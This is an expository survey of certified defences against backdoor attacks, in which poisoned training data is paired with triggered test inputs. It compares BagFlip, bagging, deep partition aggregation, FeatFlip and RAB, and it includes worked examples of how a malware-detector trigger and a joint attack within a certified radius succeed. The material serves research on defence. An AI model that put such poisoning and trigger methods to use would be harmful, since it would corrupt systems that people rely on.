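# Certificates Covering Both Poisoned Training Data and Trigger-Modified Test Inputs

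## Backdoor attacks and what a certificate against them must prove

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, then alters an input that the trained model has to classify. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, give the example of a malware detector. An attacker adds a signature, such as a particular line of code, to harmless programs that end up in the detector's training data. The detector learns to associate the signature with harmless software. The attacker then adds the same line to a malicious program, and the detector classifies the program as safe. The line of code is the trigger, the change to a test input that activates the backdoor.

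Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a malware detector by altering a small share of its training files, without changing any labels. Security companies train their detectors partly on files that strangers upload to shared platforms, where a pool of antivirus engines assigns the labels. Because an attacker can upload files but cannot choose their labels, the team added the trigger only to benign files. Their dataset described each Windows program by 2,351 numerical features, and the trigger set eight of these to chosen values. With the trigger in 6,000 files, 1% of the training set, a detector built from decision trees recognised on average fewer than 3% of the malicious programs carrying the trigger, all of which an unpoisoned detector had caught. Its accuracy on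 ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. A neural network was harder to fool, and the attack needed 32 features to reduce detection to about 5%. These figures assume an attacker who can set any feature at will. In real program files that still have to run, the team could control only 17 features, and against the tree-based detector they then needed about twice as much poisoned data for a comparable effect.

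Heuristic defences, which offer no proof, work poorly against attacks this sparse. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023), a follow-up to BagFlip, poisoned 0.1% of the same malware dataset with a three-feature trigger. The attack success rate, the share of test inputs that the model gets right without the trigger and wrong with it, was 67%. Of the five published heuristic defences tested, the best left the rate at 29%, and the other four left it between 59% and 67%. Even a heuristic defence that stopped this attack would not be guaranteed to stop the next one. A certificate is a proof about every attack within stated limits, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

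Which limits matter depends on what the attacker can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by this. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the test input. In poisoning without a trigger, the attacker changes only the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who sends spam full of words from legitimate mail. After training on it, the spam filter gives high spam scores to legitimate messages that the attacker never edited. A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input, and Vassilev and colleagues call it the only kind in the literature that requires control of both. They date the first one to 2017, when Gu and colleagues' BadNets attack put a small patch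 on some training images and changed the labels.

An attacker who runs the training code or supplies a finished model can also plant a backdoor. The certificates discussed here do not cover such an attacker. They apply only when the defender trains the model honestly and the data alone are suspect.

### The joint guarantee

Write A(D, x) for the label that comes out when one trains on dataset D and then classifies the input x. Folding training and prediction into a single function makes it possible to state the whole requirement in one line. It needs training to be repeatable, which a fixed random seed takes care of. A joint certificate for the input x then proves that

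A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

for every dataset D′ within the poisoning budget of D and every input x′ within the trigger budget of x. The poisoning budget is the largest number or share of training examples that the attacker may alter. The trigger budget is the largest change to the test input that the certificate covers.

With a poisoning budget of zero, D′ equals D, and the statement reduces to an evasion certificate, which proves that one fixed model gives the same answer for every small change to its input. With a trigger budget of zero, it reduces to a training-only certificate, which proves that the prediction on one fixed input stays the same under changes to the training data. The full statement is stronger than either, because the attacker picks D′ and x′ together and can plant in D′ the association that x′ will exploit.

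Nobody can check every case individually. Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible datasets above 10^30 when D has 1,000 examples and the attacker may change ten. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the ten examples, and the attacker can change each one in several ways. Testing just one of these datasets requires training a model on it and trying every trigger.

So far D has been the clean dataset and D′ the poisoned one, but a defender usually has D′ and has never seen D. The guarantee still holds because both budgets measure a difference, which is the same size in either direction. A defender can therefore train on suspect data, classify a suspect input, and obtain a certificate that covers, say, ten changed examples and the trigger. If the attacker stayed within those limits, the clean data and clean input would have produced the same label. Zhang and colleagues treat the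 two views as equivalent, and logically they are, but it still matters which one an experiment measures. Most of the BagFlip experiments compute certificates around clean data. If a defender's data already contain poison, it may reduce the margin and therefore the provable budget.

The equation also doesn't require the prediction to be correct. A detector that labels every file benign satisfies it for any budget. If the clean data would have led to a mistake, the certificate guarantees the same mistake under attack. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that some small changes should alter the answer. A horizontal line across the top of a handwritten 1 is a small edit, but a good classifier should respond to it. A certificate that covers this edit would guarantee the wrong digit.

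The same paper argues that certification does not help when the trigger is a physical object or a meaningful property of the scene. Vassilev and colleagues mention face-recognition attacks that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Such objects need not be small by the measure a certificate uses.

### Budgets, scores and test data

Two measures of trigger size are common. A feature-flip budget, written F_s, lets the attacker change up to s features of an example to any value. On black-and-white images, F_1 lets the attacker change one pixel. The changes can fall anywhere, so F_s covers a patch of at most s features in any position. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered example, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

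L2 budgets and feature-flip budgets cover different kinds of triggers. Take a grey image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Turning a patch of sixteen pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of 4, while brightening all 784 pixels by a barely visible 0.05 gives only 1.4. An L2 budget of 1.5 therefore covers the faint change but not the patch. A feature-flip budget of 16 covers the patch, but the faint change would need a budget of 784.

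Papers count altered training examples in incompatible ways. In BagFlip, the attacker may change existing examples but cannot add or remove any, and each altered example must stay within the same F_s budget as the test input. PECAN permits insertions and deletions and does not limit the contents of inserted examples. Changing one example counts as two modifications, a deletion and an insertion, so a PECAN radius of 600 corresponds to 300 changed examples. Insertion is arguably the natural model for the malware case, because uploading a file adds an example to the pool. A proof about changed examples covers an upload only if we can treat the marked file as a replacement for one that would otherwise have been in the pool.

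Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also exclude insertion and deletion, but they separate limits that earlier work tied together. Their attacker has four budgets: the number of altered training examples, the change to each one's features, the change to each one's label, and the change to the test input. They recommend mapping all the combinations of budgets under which a prediction stays the same, since a larger value for one budget can mean a smaller limit on another.

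Most papers report one number for each test input, the certified radius, which is the largest poisoning budget for which the method can prove the prediction stable at a fixed trigger budget. A radius computed for F_1 is not a guarantee for F_2. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the method both classifies correctly and proves stable at a stated budget. With 60,000 training images, certified accuracy at 0.5% poisoning is the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least 300 changed images.

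When the radius is smaller than the budget, a method can abstain, or refuse to predict. The user then gets no answer instead of an unproved one. Certified accuracy and the abstention rate can add up to less than 100%, because a prediction can be provably stable but wrong.

What a budget amounts to also depends on the data. The same handful of datasets appears in nearly all the experiments:

| Dataset | Contents | Features per example | Training / test examples |
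|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small grey images of handwritten digits | 784 | 60,000 / 10,000 |
| MNIST-17 | Only the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST | 784 | 13,007 / 2,163 |
| MNIST-01 | Only the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST | 784 | 12,665 / 2,115 |
| CIFAR10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes | 3,072 | 50,000 / 10,000 |
| CIFAR10-02 | Only classes 0 and 2 (airplanes and birds) from CIFAR10 | 3,072 | 10,000 / 2,000 |
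| EMBER | Windows program files, malicious or benign | 2,351 | 600,000 / 200,000 |
| Contagio | PDF files, malicious or benign | 135 | 6,000 / 4,000 |

CIFAR10 has three features per pixel, one per colour channel, so an F_1 certificate on CIFAR10 does not cover an arbitrary change to even one pixel. The two-class subsets are much easier than the full datasets. Guessing gets half the answers right, and a good result on MNIST-01 is weak evidence about performance on all ten digits.

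### Randomized smoothing and the worst-case vote

Randomized smoothing, which researchers first developed against evasion attacks, is one way to avoid enumeration. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the majority label. Against backdoors, the method randomizes the training dataset and the test input together. An ordinary training procedure, called the base learner, produces a model from each altered copy of the dataset, and that model's label for an altered copy of the input counts as one vote. The certificate covers the result of the vote, not the prediction of any single model.

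The vote's stability depends little on the base learner being a neural network. Given a particular noisy dataset and noisy input, the base learner produces the same label whether the pair came from clean or poisoned originals. So the attacker can influence the vote only by changing how likely each noisy pair is. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, these probabilities shift only slightly, and a lopsided vote cannot flip.

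Zhang and colleagues make this exact with an example that has four possible outcomes. Its numbers fit a toy dataset from the same paper, which has two training images with a single black-or-white pixel each. The method draws one image at random, flips its pixel with probability 0.2, and trains on the result. Suppose the attacker has flipped the second image's pixel. The ratio in the last column is the clean probability divided by the poisoned one.

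| What the method trains on | Probability, clean data | Probability, poisoned data | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second image, with its clean pixel value | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| First image, pixel kept | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| First image, pixel flipped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Second image, with the opposite pixel value | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Suppose the winning label gets 0.95 of the vote on clean data. How much of that share an attacker could remove depends on which outcomes supply the votes. Because the method treats the base learner as a black box, the bound must hold in the worst case, where the winning votes fall as much as possible on the outcomes that poisoning makes rarer.

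The worst case uses the outcome with ratio 4 first, which supplies 0.4 of the clean vote but only 0.1 after poisoning. The two outcomes with ratio 1 supply another 0.5 both before and after poisoning. The last 0.05 of the clean vote has to come from the outcome with ratio 0.25. Poisoning makes that outcome four times as likely, so it supplies 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 after poisoning. The worst-case vote is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8. With two labels, anything above 0.5 wins, so the prediction is provably stable.

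This greedy filling is an application of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The BagFlip paper compares it to filling a knapsack at the lowest cost with items that can be cut to size, where an outcome's clean probability is its volume and its poisoned probability is its cost. The lowest vote that any arrangement gives is exactly 0.8, so improving the bound requires an assumption about the base learner.

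The same arithmetic gives a worst case of 0.6 for a clean vote of 0.9. A clean vote of 0.8 drops to exactly 0.5, so the proof fails despite the comfortable majority on clean data. With more than two labels, the lower bound on the winner's vote must exceed an upper bound on the runner-up's.

The method finds the certified radius by repeating the calculation for different numbers of altered examples and taking the largest number that passes. It only has to consider an attacker who uses the whole budget, because that attacker pushes the two sets of probabilities furthest apart. But for a real dataset, the table would have exponentially many rows, so a usable method needs to group outcomes with equal ratios or bound their total effect without listing them.

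The example assumed a clean vote of 0.95, but nobody can compute the clean vote exactly, since that would mean training on every possible noisy dataset. Zhang and colleagues instead train 1,000 models on random noisy copies and count their votes. They use a standard Clopper-Pearson interval to turn the count into a lower bound on the true share, then use that bound in the worst-case calculation. In their experiments the confidence level is 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampled votes were misleading about the true vote, not the chance that an attack succeeds. Even when all 1,000 models agree, the lower bound is about 0.99 instead of 1, which limits what the method can certify.

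Training 1,000 new models for every input would take far too much computation, so the same models serve many inputs. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this reuse by dividing the 0.1% allowance evenly among the inputs. Dividing it among the 10,000 MNIST test images lowers the bound for a unanimous vote to about 0.98. The allowance covers only a number of predictions fixed in advance, after which the defender must train a new set of models. In the PECAN paper, Zhang and colleagues give this limit as a main reason to prefer deterministic certificates, which involve no sampling and let the defender reuse the same models for any number of inputs.

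## What a training-only certificate says about an input with a trigger

Besides adding noise, one can make a vote stable by training each model on a small part of the training data. A few altered examples can then affect only a few models, and the rest vote as they would have anyway. The two standard training-only certificates use this method. Neither limits how the attacker may change an example, so a training image may carry a trigger of any size.

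### Deep partition aggregation and bagging

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k disjoint parts and trains one model on each. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example's contents. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values modulo k. If the assignment depended on an example's position in the dataset, a single insertion could move all the later examples into different parts. With the hash, inserting or deleting an example changes only one part, and so changes at most one model's vote. Modifying an example can change two votes, because the new version may land in a different part. The method also sorts each part before training, so the order of the training data has no effect.

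The rest is counting. A model that switches from the winning label to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two votes. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the certified radius in insertions and deletions is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The radius can never exceed k/2. A large radius therefore needs many models, which leaves little data for each. On MNIST with 3,000 models, each model saw about 20 digits and got only half of the test images right on average. The vote still got 93% right, and it was correct with a radius of at least 509 on half of the test images. Photographs are harder to learn from so few examples. The best median radius on CIFAR10 was 9, with 50 models, which covers four changed photographs out of 50,000.

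Bagging is an older ensemble method in which each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the whole dataset. (Here k is the number of examples per model, not the number of models.) Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out what it guarantees. If the attacker has changed a share R of the examples, a single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − R, and a whole sample misses them with probability (1 − R)^k. Models trained on untouched samples vote as before. In the worst case all the others switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice their share of the vote. The prediction is therefore stable if

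(1 − R)^k > 1 − g/2

where g is the winner's share of the vote minus the runner-up's.

With k = 100 and a unanimous vote, g is 1 and the condition becomes (1 − R)^100 > 0.5, which holds when R is below about 0.69%, or 414 of the 60,000 MNIST images. If the vote splits 80 to 20, g is 0.6 and the limit falls to 0.36%, or 213 images. Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius for bagging without assuming something about the base learner.

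In practice, sampling error lowers the limit slightly. For the 10,000 MNIST test images, the lower bound for a unanimous vote is 0.984, so (1 − R)^100 must exceed 0.516, which limits R to 0.66%. When Zhang and colleagues ran bagging on MNIST with k = 100 for the BagFlip paper, its certified accuracy fell to zero at that limit. At 0.5% poisoning, certified accuracy was 67%, compared with 95% accuracy without poisoning.

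A smaller k raises the maximum amount of poisoning that can be certified against, but gives each model fewer files to learn from. To certify anything against the 1% poisoning that Severi and colleagues used, k can be at most 68, so each model would have to learn to recognise malware from at most 68 files.

Whether deep partition aggregation or bagging looks stronger depends partly on the unit used to measure poisoning. A radius of 509 for deep partition aggregation covers only 254 changed training images, while bagging with k = 100 still certified 61% of MNIST test images against about 320 changed training images. Deep partition aggregation looks stronger against an attacker who only inserts images, because bagging with k = 100 cannot certify more than 417 insertions even after a unanimous vote.

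### The poisoning half and the trigger half

Both theorems hold the test input fixed, but they do not require it to be clean. Suppose a defender applies either one to an input x′ that carries a trigger. If the radius at x′ covers the attacker's changes, the certificate proves that

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′)

This is the poisoning half of the joint guarantee: the poisoned data give the same label to this triggered input as the clean data would have given. The trigger half is

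A(D, x′) = A(D, x)

which means that the trigger would not have changed the answer of a model trained on clean data. If both equations hold for every D′ and x′ within the budgets, the joint guarantee follows. The joint guarantee also implies both of them, so nothing else is missing. A training-only certificate supplies the poisoning half alone.

Researchers disagree about whether a training-only certificate counts as a certified defence against backdoors. In the PECAN paper, Zhang and colleagues write that deep partition aggregation can handle poisoned training data but not a trigger as well, and the BagFlip paper takes the same view of bagging. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, count both methods as certified against backdoors, and define certified accuracy for a backdoor attack as accuracy on test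 inputs that already carry the trigger. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, treat protection against the poisoning alone as the goal of a backdoor certificate, reasoning that an attacker who achieves nothing by planting the trigger in the training data has no backdoor.

Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that voting defences of this kind also protect against backdoors if the trigger fails when there is no poisoning. That condition amounts to assuming the half of the guarantee that concerns the trigger. Most of the dispute is about definitions, which are not always applied consistently. The BagFlip paper credits the nearest-neighbour certificate, which covers a vote among the training examples closest to the input, with handling backdoor attacks. But that certificate's theorem holds the test input fixed, just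 as the bagging theorem does.

The poisoning half is useful because it needs no trigger budget. The defender computes the radius on the input as it arrives, so the guarantee applies even to physical triggers such as sunglasses, and the defender does not need to know whether the input contains a trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary mark, such as a white square in the corner of a photograph, a model trained on clean data is unlikely to react to it, so the label that model would give is probably correct.

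One experiment, in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022), gives some support for this. Bagging on CIFAR10 had an average certified radius of 359.0 on ordinary test images and 357.5 on images with a white 2 × 2 pixel patch in the bottom right corner. The voting models were linear classifiers on top of a large pretrained image encoder. The paper's explanation is that a model very likely predicts the same label with or without such a small patch. But the averages include only correctly classified images, so the second figure excludes any image that the patch caused the vote to misclassify. The experiment also used one fixed patch and did not search for the most damaging one.

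An attacker who chooses the trigger carefully can break the assumption. A malware author can build the trigger from feature values that honest data already associate with harmless software, and even a cleanly trained model may then misclassify the file. In that case the certificate can be valid even though the label is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tested deep partition aggregation on poisoned malware data, it classified 34% of the malicious test files as harmless with a radius large enough to cover the poisoning. If those radii were computed on the triggered files, the theorem implies that the same ensemble trained on clean data would also have classified every one of these files as harmless, so the three-feature trigger would have been enough without any poison.

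### A joint attack inside the certified radius

Papers usually report the certified radius on clean test inputs, which does not measure protection against backdoors. For example, suppose nine models, trained on disjoint parts of a dataset, vote on a malicious file x. Seven vote "malicious" and two vote "benign", so the gap is five and the certified radius is two.

Now the attacker adds a trigger to the file. Even without poisoning, the trigger changes the votes of two of the seven models that voted "malicious", which leaves a vote of five to four. Suppose no other trigger within the budget changes more votes. The attacker also inserts one training file, a harmless program carrying the trigger, which is assigned to the part of the training data used by one of the five models that still vote "malicious". That model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software but classifies files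 without the trigger as before.

| Training data | Vote on the clean file x | Vote on the triggered file x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 malicious, 2 benign (radius 2) | 5 malicious, 4 benign (radius 0) |
| One file inserted | 7 malicious, 2 benign (radius 2) | 4 malicious, 5 benign (radius 0) |

The radius of two on x is correct, since no two insertions can change the label of the clean file. An evasion certificate for the cleanly trained ensemble would also be correct, because no trigger within the budget flips its vote. The joint attack still succeeds with only one insertion, because the trigger removes most of the margin and the poison removes the rest. Each certificate assumes that its own kind of attack must overcome the whole margin.

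A defender who computes the radius on x′ gets zero, so the method gives no false assurance about the file that arrived. The error is to apply the radius computed on x to x′.

### Why an evasion certificate on the trained model does not supply the trigger half

Computing the training-only radius on the input that arrives, x′, and then running an evasion certificate on the trained ensemble does not rule out the trigger's effect. That would require proving that a model trained on D gives x and x′ the same label, and the defender has only the model trained on D′. For that model, an evasion certificate around x′ proves that A(D′, x) = A(D′, x′). The training-only certificate proves that A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′). Neither equation involves A(D, x), the label that the clean data would have given to the clean file.

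Both certificates can hold while the attack succeeds. Suppose again that there are nine models, and that with clean training data they call the clean file malicious by five votes to four. The trigger alone changes three of those five votes, so the triggered file gets two votes for "malicious" and seven for "benign". The attacker then inserts one training file that makes one of the other two models vote "benign" on this file with or without the trigger. The clean file now gets four votes for "malicious" and five for "benign", and the triggered file gets one for "malicious" and eight for "benign".

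The defender sees only the poisoned ensemble and the triggered file, and finds eight votes for "benign" and a certified radius of three. The evasion certificate can pass too, because the poisoned ensemble classifies both versions of the file as "benign" and could do the same for every other input within the trigger budget. Both proofs are valid and the attacker has stayed within both budgets, but an ensemble trained on clean data would have classified the clean file as "malicious".

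The remaining step is to show that A(D′, x) = A(D, x), which is a poisoning certificate for the clean input x. Since the defender doesn't know which of the inputs near x′ is the clean one, the ensemble has to give the same label, with a large enough radius, on all of them. For a tiny trigger budget, the defender could check every case. If MNIST images are reduced to black and white, only 785 inputs lie within one pixel of a given image, including the image itself, and it is feasible to run every model on each. Within 16 pixels there are more than 10^32 inputs, which is too many to check.

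For larger triggers, a method has to bound the votes on all these inputs without listing them. PECAN does this by running an evasion check on each model in the vote instead of on the ensemble. Randomized smoothing can cover changes to both the training data and the test input in a single worst-case calculation.

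## Noise over the whole training set and the test input

In 2020, two research groups extended randomized smoothing from the test input to the training data. Both wrote the data as one long vector, added random noise to its entries, and proved that the vote stays the same under any change to the vector below a certain total size. One group measured that size by the number of changed entries and the other by Euclidean distance.

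### Counting changed pixels and labels

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) joins all the training features and labels and the features of the test input into one vector. The noise keeps each entry with probability β and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, chosen uniformly at random. For a label, these are the other classes. Each noisy copy of the vector produces one vote. Later papers call the method FeatFlip.

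The result is a joint certificate in the full sense. The winning label stays the same whenever

changed training features + changed training labels + changed test features ≤ R

where R depends on β and on a lower bound for the winner's share of the vote. The attacker may divide the changes in any way. But the budget is a total, so the attacker pays for a trigger again in every example that carries it. Setting s pixels in m training images, relabelling those images and setting the same pixels in the test image takes s(m + 1) + m changes. The smallest possible backdoor uses two: one pixel in a single training image, which keeps its label, and one pixel in the test image.

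Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST-17, with every pixel rounded to black or white. They used 100 training images, 1,000 test images and 10,000 small neural networks, with β = 0.9 and a confidence level of 99.9%. The vector had 79,284 entries. Certified accuracy was 36% against two changed entries in total.

Two changes is also the most that this set-up could certify. When noise flips each black-or-white entry with probability 0.1, the worst-case calculation requires the winner to have more than 94.4% of the vote for one change, 99.4% for two and 99.93% for three. Even if all 10,000 models agree, the lower bound on the true share falls just short of 99.93%. Each further change cuts the permitted share of dissenting votes to a ninth, so certifying it takes about nine times as many models, even when they are unanimous.

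Stronger noise lets the method certify predictions against more changes but makes the images harder to learn from. Suppose an attacker sets one pixel in 0.1% of the 13,007 training images of MNIST-17 and in the test image, which makes 14 changes. Even with a unanimous vote from 10,000 models, the method could certify a prediction against this attack only if the noise flipped roughly 30% of all pixels. At 50%, a black-and-white image contains no information. The malware attack of Severi and colleagues involves far more changes than the method can handle, since it modifies eight features in 6,000 training files and one test file, for a total of 48,008 changes.

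Wang and colleagues concluded that smoothing can defend against backdoors in theory but that existing methods have "limited effectiveness". Weber and colleagues later described the Wang paper as having no evaluation or analysis, but it does include an experiment on MNIST.

### RAB and the total norm

RAB, the method of Weber and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training example and leaves the labels alone. Let p_A be a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and δᵢ the attacker's change to the features of training example i. The prediction is stable if

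√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations: a normally distributed quantity has a 99% chance of lying below its mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

This formula comes from applying the worst-case vote to Gaussian noise. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, only the length L of the attacker's total change matters. In the worst case, the change reduces the winner's share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ) and raises the runner-up's from p_B to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + L/σ). The shares become equal when L reaches the right-hand side of the formula. Weber and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. They also derive a bound for uniform noise, which certifies nothing if the attacker moves any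 one feature by the full width of the noise. They used Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gave a better radius.

For example, if σ = 1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 2.33. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1. If the attacker does this in m training images, the total change has length √m, which stays below 2.33 for up to five images. If the one-pixel trigger in the test image is counted too, the length is √(m + 1), and the limit falls to four training images.

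### Whether RAB covers the trigger in the test input

Researchers disagree about whether the test image belongs in that sum. In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues describe RAB as a defence against backdoor attacks, but say its certificates are too weak to be practical. Rose and Oprea also use RAB as a backdoor certificate when they compare it with their own method. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) place RAB among methods whose notion of robustness does not capture joint changes to training and test data, but they count the method of Wang and colleagues as joint.

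The RAB paper contains support for both views. Its main theorem allows noise on the test input as well as on the training data, and it covers an attacker who changes either or both. But the radius formula comes from a corollary of that theorem, which proves that

g(x + Ω, D + Δ) = g(x + Ω, D)

where g is the label that wins the vote, Ω is the trigger and Δ is the set of changes to the training features. The same triggered input appears on both sides, so this is only the poisoning half of the joint guarantee. In the proof, Weber and colleagues apply the main theorem to a change that leaves the test input as it is. The certificate that RAB computes therefore does not cover the test-time change.

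RAB does add noise to the test input, but it does so because models that have only seen noisy images do badly on clean ones. Each model adds its own noise vector to every input it classifies. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%. The vector comes from a random number generator seeded with a hash of the trained model's file, so it is fixed once training ends. Weber and colleagues treat it as part of the model. Their main theorem covers a change to the test input only if the test noise is random and independent of the training noise.

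The repair is to draw each model's test noise independently from the same Gaussian. RAB's main theorem then gives the same radius with ‖Ω‖² added under the square root. Saxena and colleagues are right about the certificate RAB computes, while Rose and Oprea use the kind of bound its main theorem supports. The numerical difference is small. When the trigger has the same size everywhere, the test input counts as one more poisoned sample, so the limit in the example drops from five training images to four.

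Changed labels are a larger omission. The attacker in the RAB paper may relabel the poisoned examples, but the dataset D in the equation has clean features with the altered labels. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 50 images of a 7 and labels them all as 1. RAB then compares the result with the vote of models trained on 50 clean images of a 7 that are still labelled 1. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their system can remain vulnerable to label flipping. Even the repaired certificate is a full joint guarantee only against attackers who do not change labels, whereas the method of Wang and colleagues counts each changed label towards its budget.

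### What RAB certified in experiments

In their neural-network experiments, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST or CIFAR10 training images (60 and 50 images, respectively) and on 1% of ImageNette. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data, so it takes the pretrained weights as given. The triggers were a single pixel, four pixels, or a faint random pattern over the whole image, each with an L2 norm of 0.1. The ranges below cover all three triggers.

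| Dataset | σ | Models | Accuracy without trigger, standard training | Accuracy without trigger, RAB | RAB accuracy on successful triggers | RAB certified accuracy on successful triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1,000 | 92.7–92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6–41.2% | 23.1–24.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 59.4–60.5% | 56.7–56.8% | 42.8–42.9% | 24.1–24.5% |
| ImageNette | 0.2 | 200 | 93.0–94.8% | 91.5–91.8% | 29.9–38.6% | 9.2–15.9% |

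The last two columns count only triggered test images that fooled a network with standard training, so a standard network scores zero on them by construction, and the figures are not comparable with certified accuracy over a whole test set. On MNIST, a heuristic defence that clusters the network's internal activations classified 57% to 64% of these images correctly, more than RAB did, but without a proof for any of them. On CIFAR10, RAB did better than all three heuristic defences in the comparison.

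A trigger of length 0.1 is very faint. It can change a single pixel by a tenth of the range from black to white, or change every pixel of an MNIST image equally by less than one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

The small training sets also make the results look better than they would at full scale. With σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote from 1,000 models, RAB can certify a radius of at most about 1.23, which is enough to cover triggers of length 0.1 in all 60 fine-tuning images. If the trigger turns one pixel from black to white, the same radius covers only one training image, or none if the change to the test image also counts toward the radius.

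Weber and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the model, but it did not significantly improve certified accuracy.

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, RAB can compute the vote exactly instead of estimating it from sampled models. Once a training example has Gaussian noise added, its squared distance from the input follows a known probability distribution. The algorithm sorts the distances into 200 levels and calculates each training example's probability of landing in each level. It then adds up the probability of every combination of labels among the K nearest examples, which decide the prediction. A recursion keeps the computation proportional to the square of the number of training examples, or to the number itself when K is 1. With K = 3, certifying one input took about 2.5 seconds. Because there is no sampling error, p_A can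 come much closer to 1 than in a vote of 1,000 models, so the radius can be larger.

The exact method puts no noise on the test input, so its certificate too covers only poisoned training data, not trigger-modified test inputs. Extending it to cover both would take more than the simple repair described above, because the calculation treats the test input's distances to different training examples as independent, and noise on the test input would shift all of them together.

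On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails each described by 57 features, the exact method certified 33% to 42% of the triggered emails that had fooled the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier. On MNIST and CIFAR10 images the figure was below 2%, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise images.

### Why the required noise keeps growing

RAB's formula does not include the number of training examples, so with the same noise and vote shares, the radius is 2.33 for a training set of 100 images and for one of 60,000. But an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data poisons more examples as the dataset grows. If a trigger of length ε appears in m training examples and in the test input, the total change is ε√(m + 1), and σ has to grow in proportion. The table assumes triggers of length 1 and vote shares of 0.99 and 0.01.

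| Poisoned training images | Share of MNIST | Total change, including the test image | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.007% | 2.2 | 0.96 |
| 60 | 0.1% | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| 600 | 1% | 24.5 | 10.5 |

MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so at 0.1% poisoning the noise on each pixel would already have a standard deviation more than three times the difference between black and white. With a large training set, a model may be able to average out some of the noise in the training images. But it receives only one noisy copy of the test image, and 99% of the models still have to classify that copy correctly.

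Rose and Oprea conclude that noise on this scale would destroy accuracy. In their comparison, RAB certified no test images on MNIST-17 beyond 0.5% poisoning, while their method certified over 45% of them at 2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of both 2020 methods to the curse of dimensionality, a name for problems that get worse as the number of features grows. Another cause is that the budgets measure the total norm of the changes, regardless of how many examples are changed. A radius of 2.33 covers a change of 2.33 to one image, but it also covers a change of 0.0095 to every one of 60,000 images. A typical backdoor attacker alters only a small share of the examples, and a certificate based on the total norm doesn't take advantage of this. Every noisy copy of the training set also contains all the poisoned examples, so only the noise can mask their effect. If a model is instead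 trained on a small random sample of the data, that sample contains only a few poisoned examples or none.

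## Small random training sets with flipped features: BagFlip

BagFlip trains each model on a small random sample of the training data and adds noise to both the sample and the test input. It takes the sampling from bagging and the noise from FeatFlip, a 2020 method by Wang and colleagues. Sampling keeps most altered examples out of any one model's training set, and noise partly hides the changes in those that get in. Noise on the test input partly hides the trigger, which bagging alone cannot do.

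### How BagFlip trains and votes

To get one vote on an input x, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Draw k examples at random, with replacement, from the n training examples.
2. Keep each feature of each drawn example with probability ρ, and otherwise replace it with one of its other possible values, chosen uniformly. If the attacker may change labels, flip the labels in the same way.
3. Train a model on the result with the base learner.
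4. Flip the features of x at random in the same way, and let the model classify this noisy copy.

They repeat this 1,000 times and return the label with the most votes. The name BagFlip-0.8 means that ρ is 0.8.

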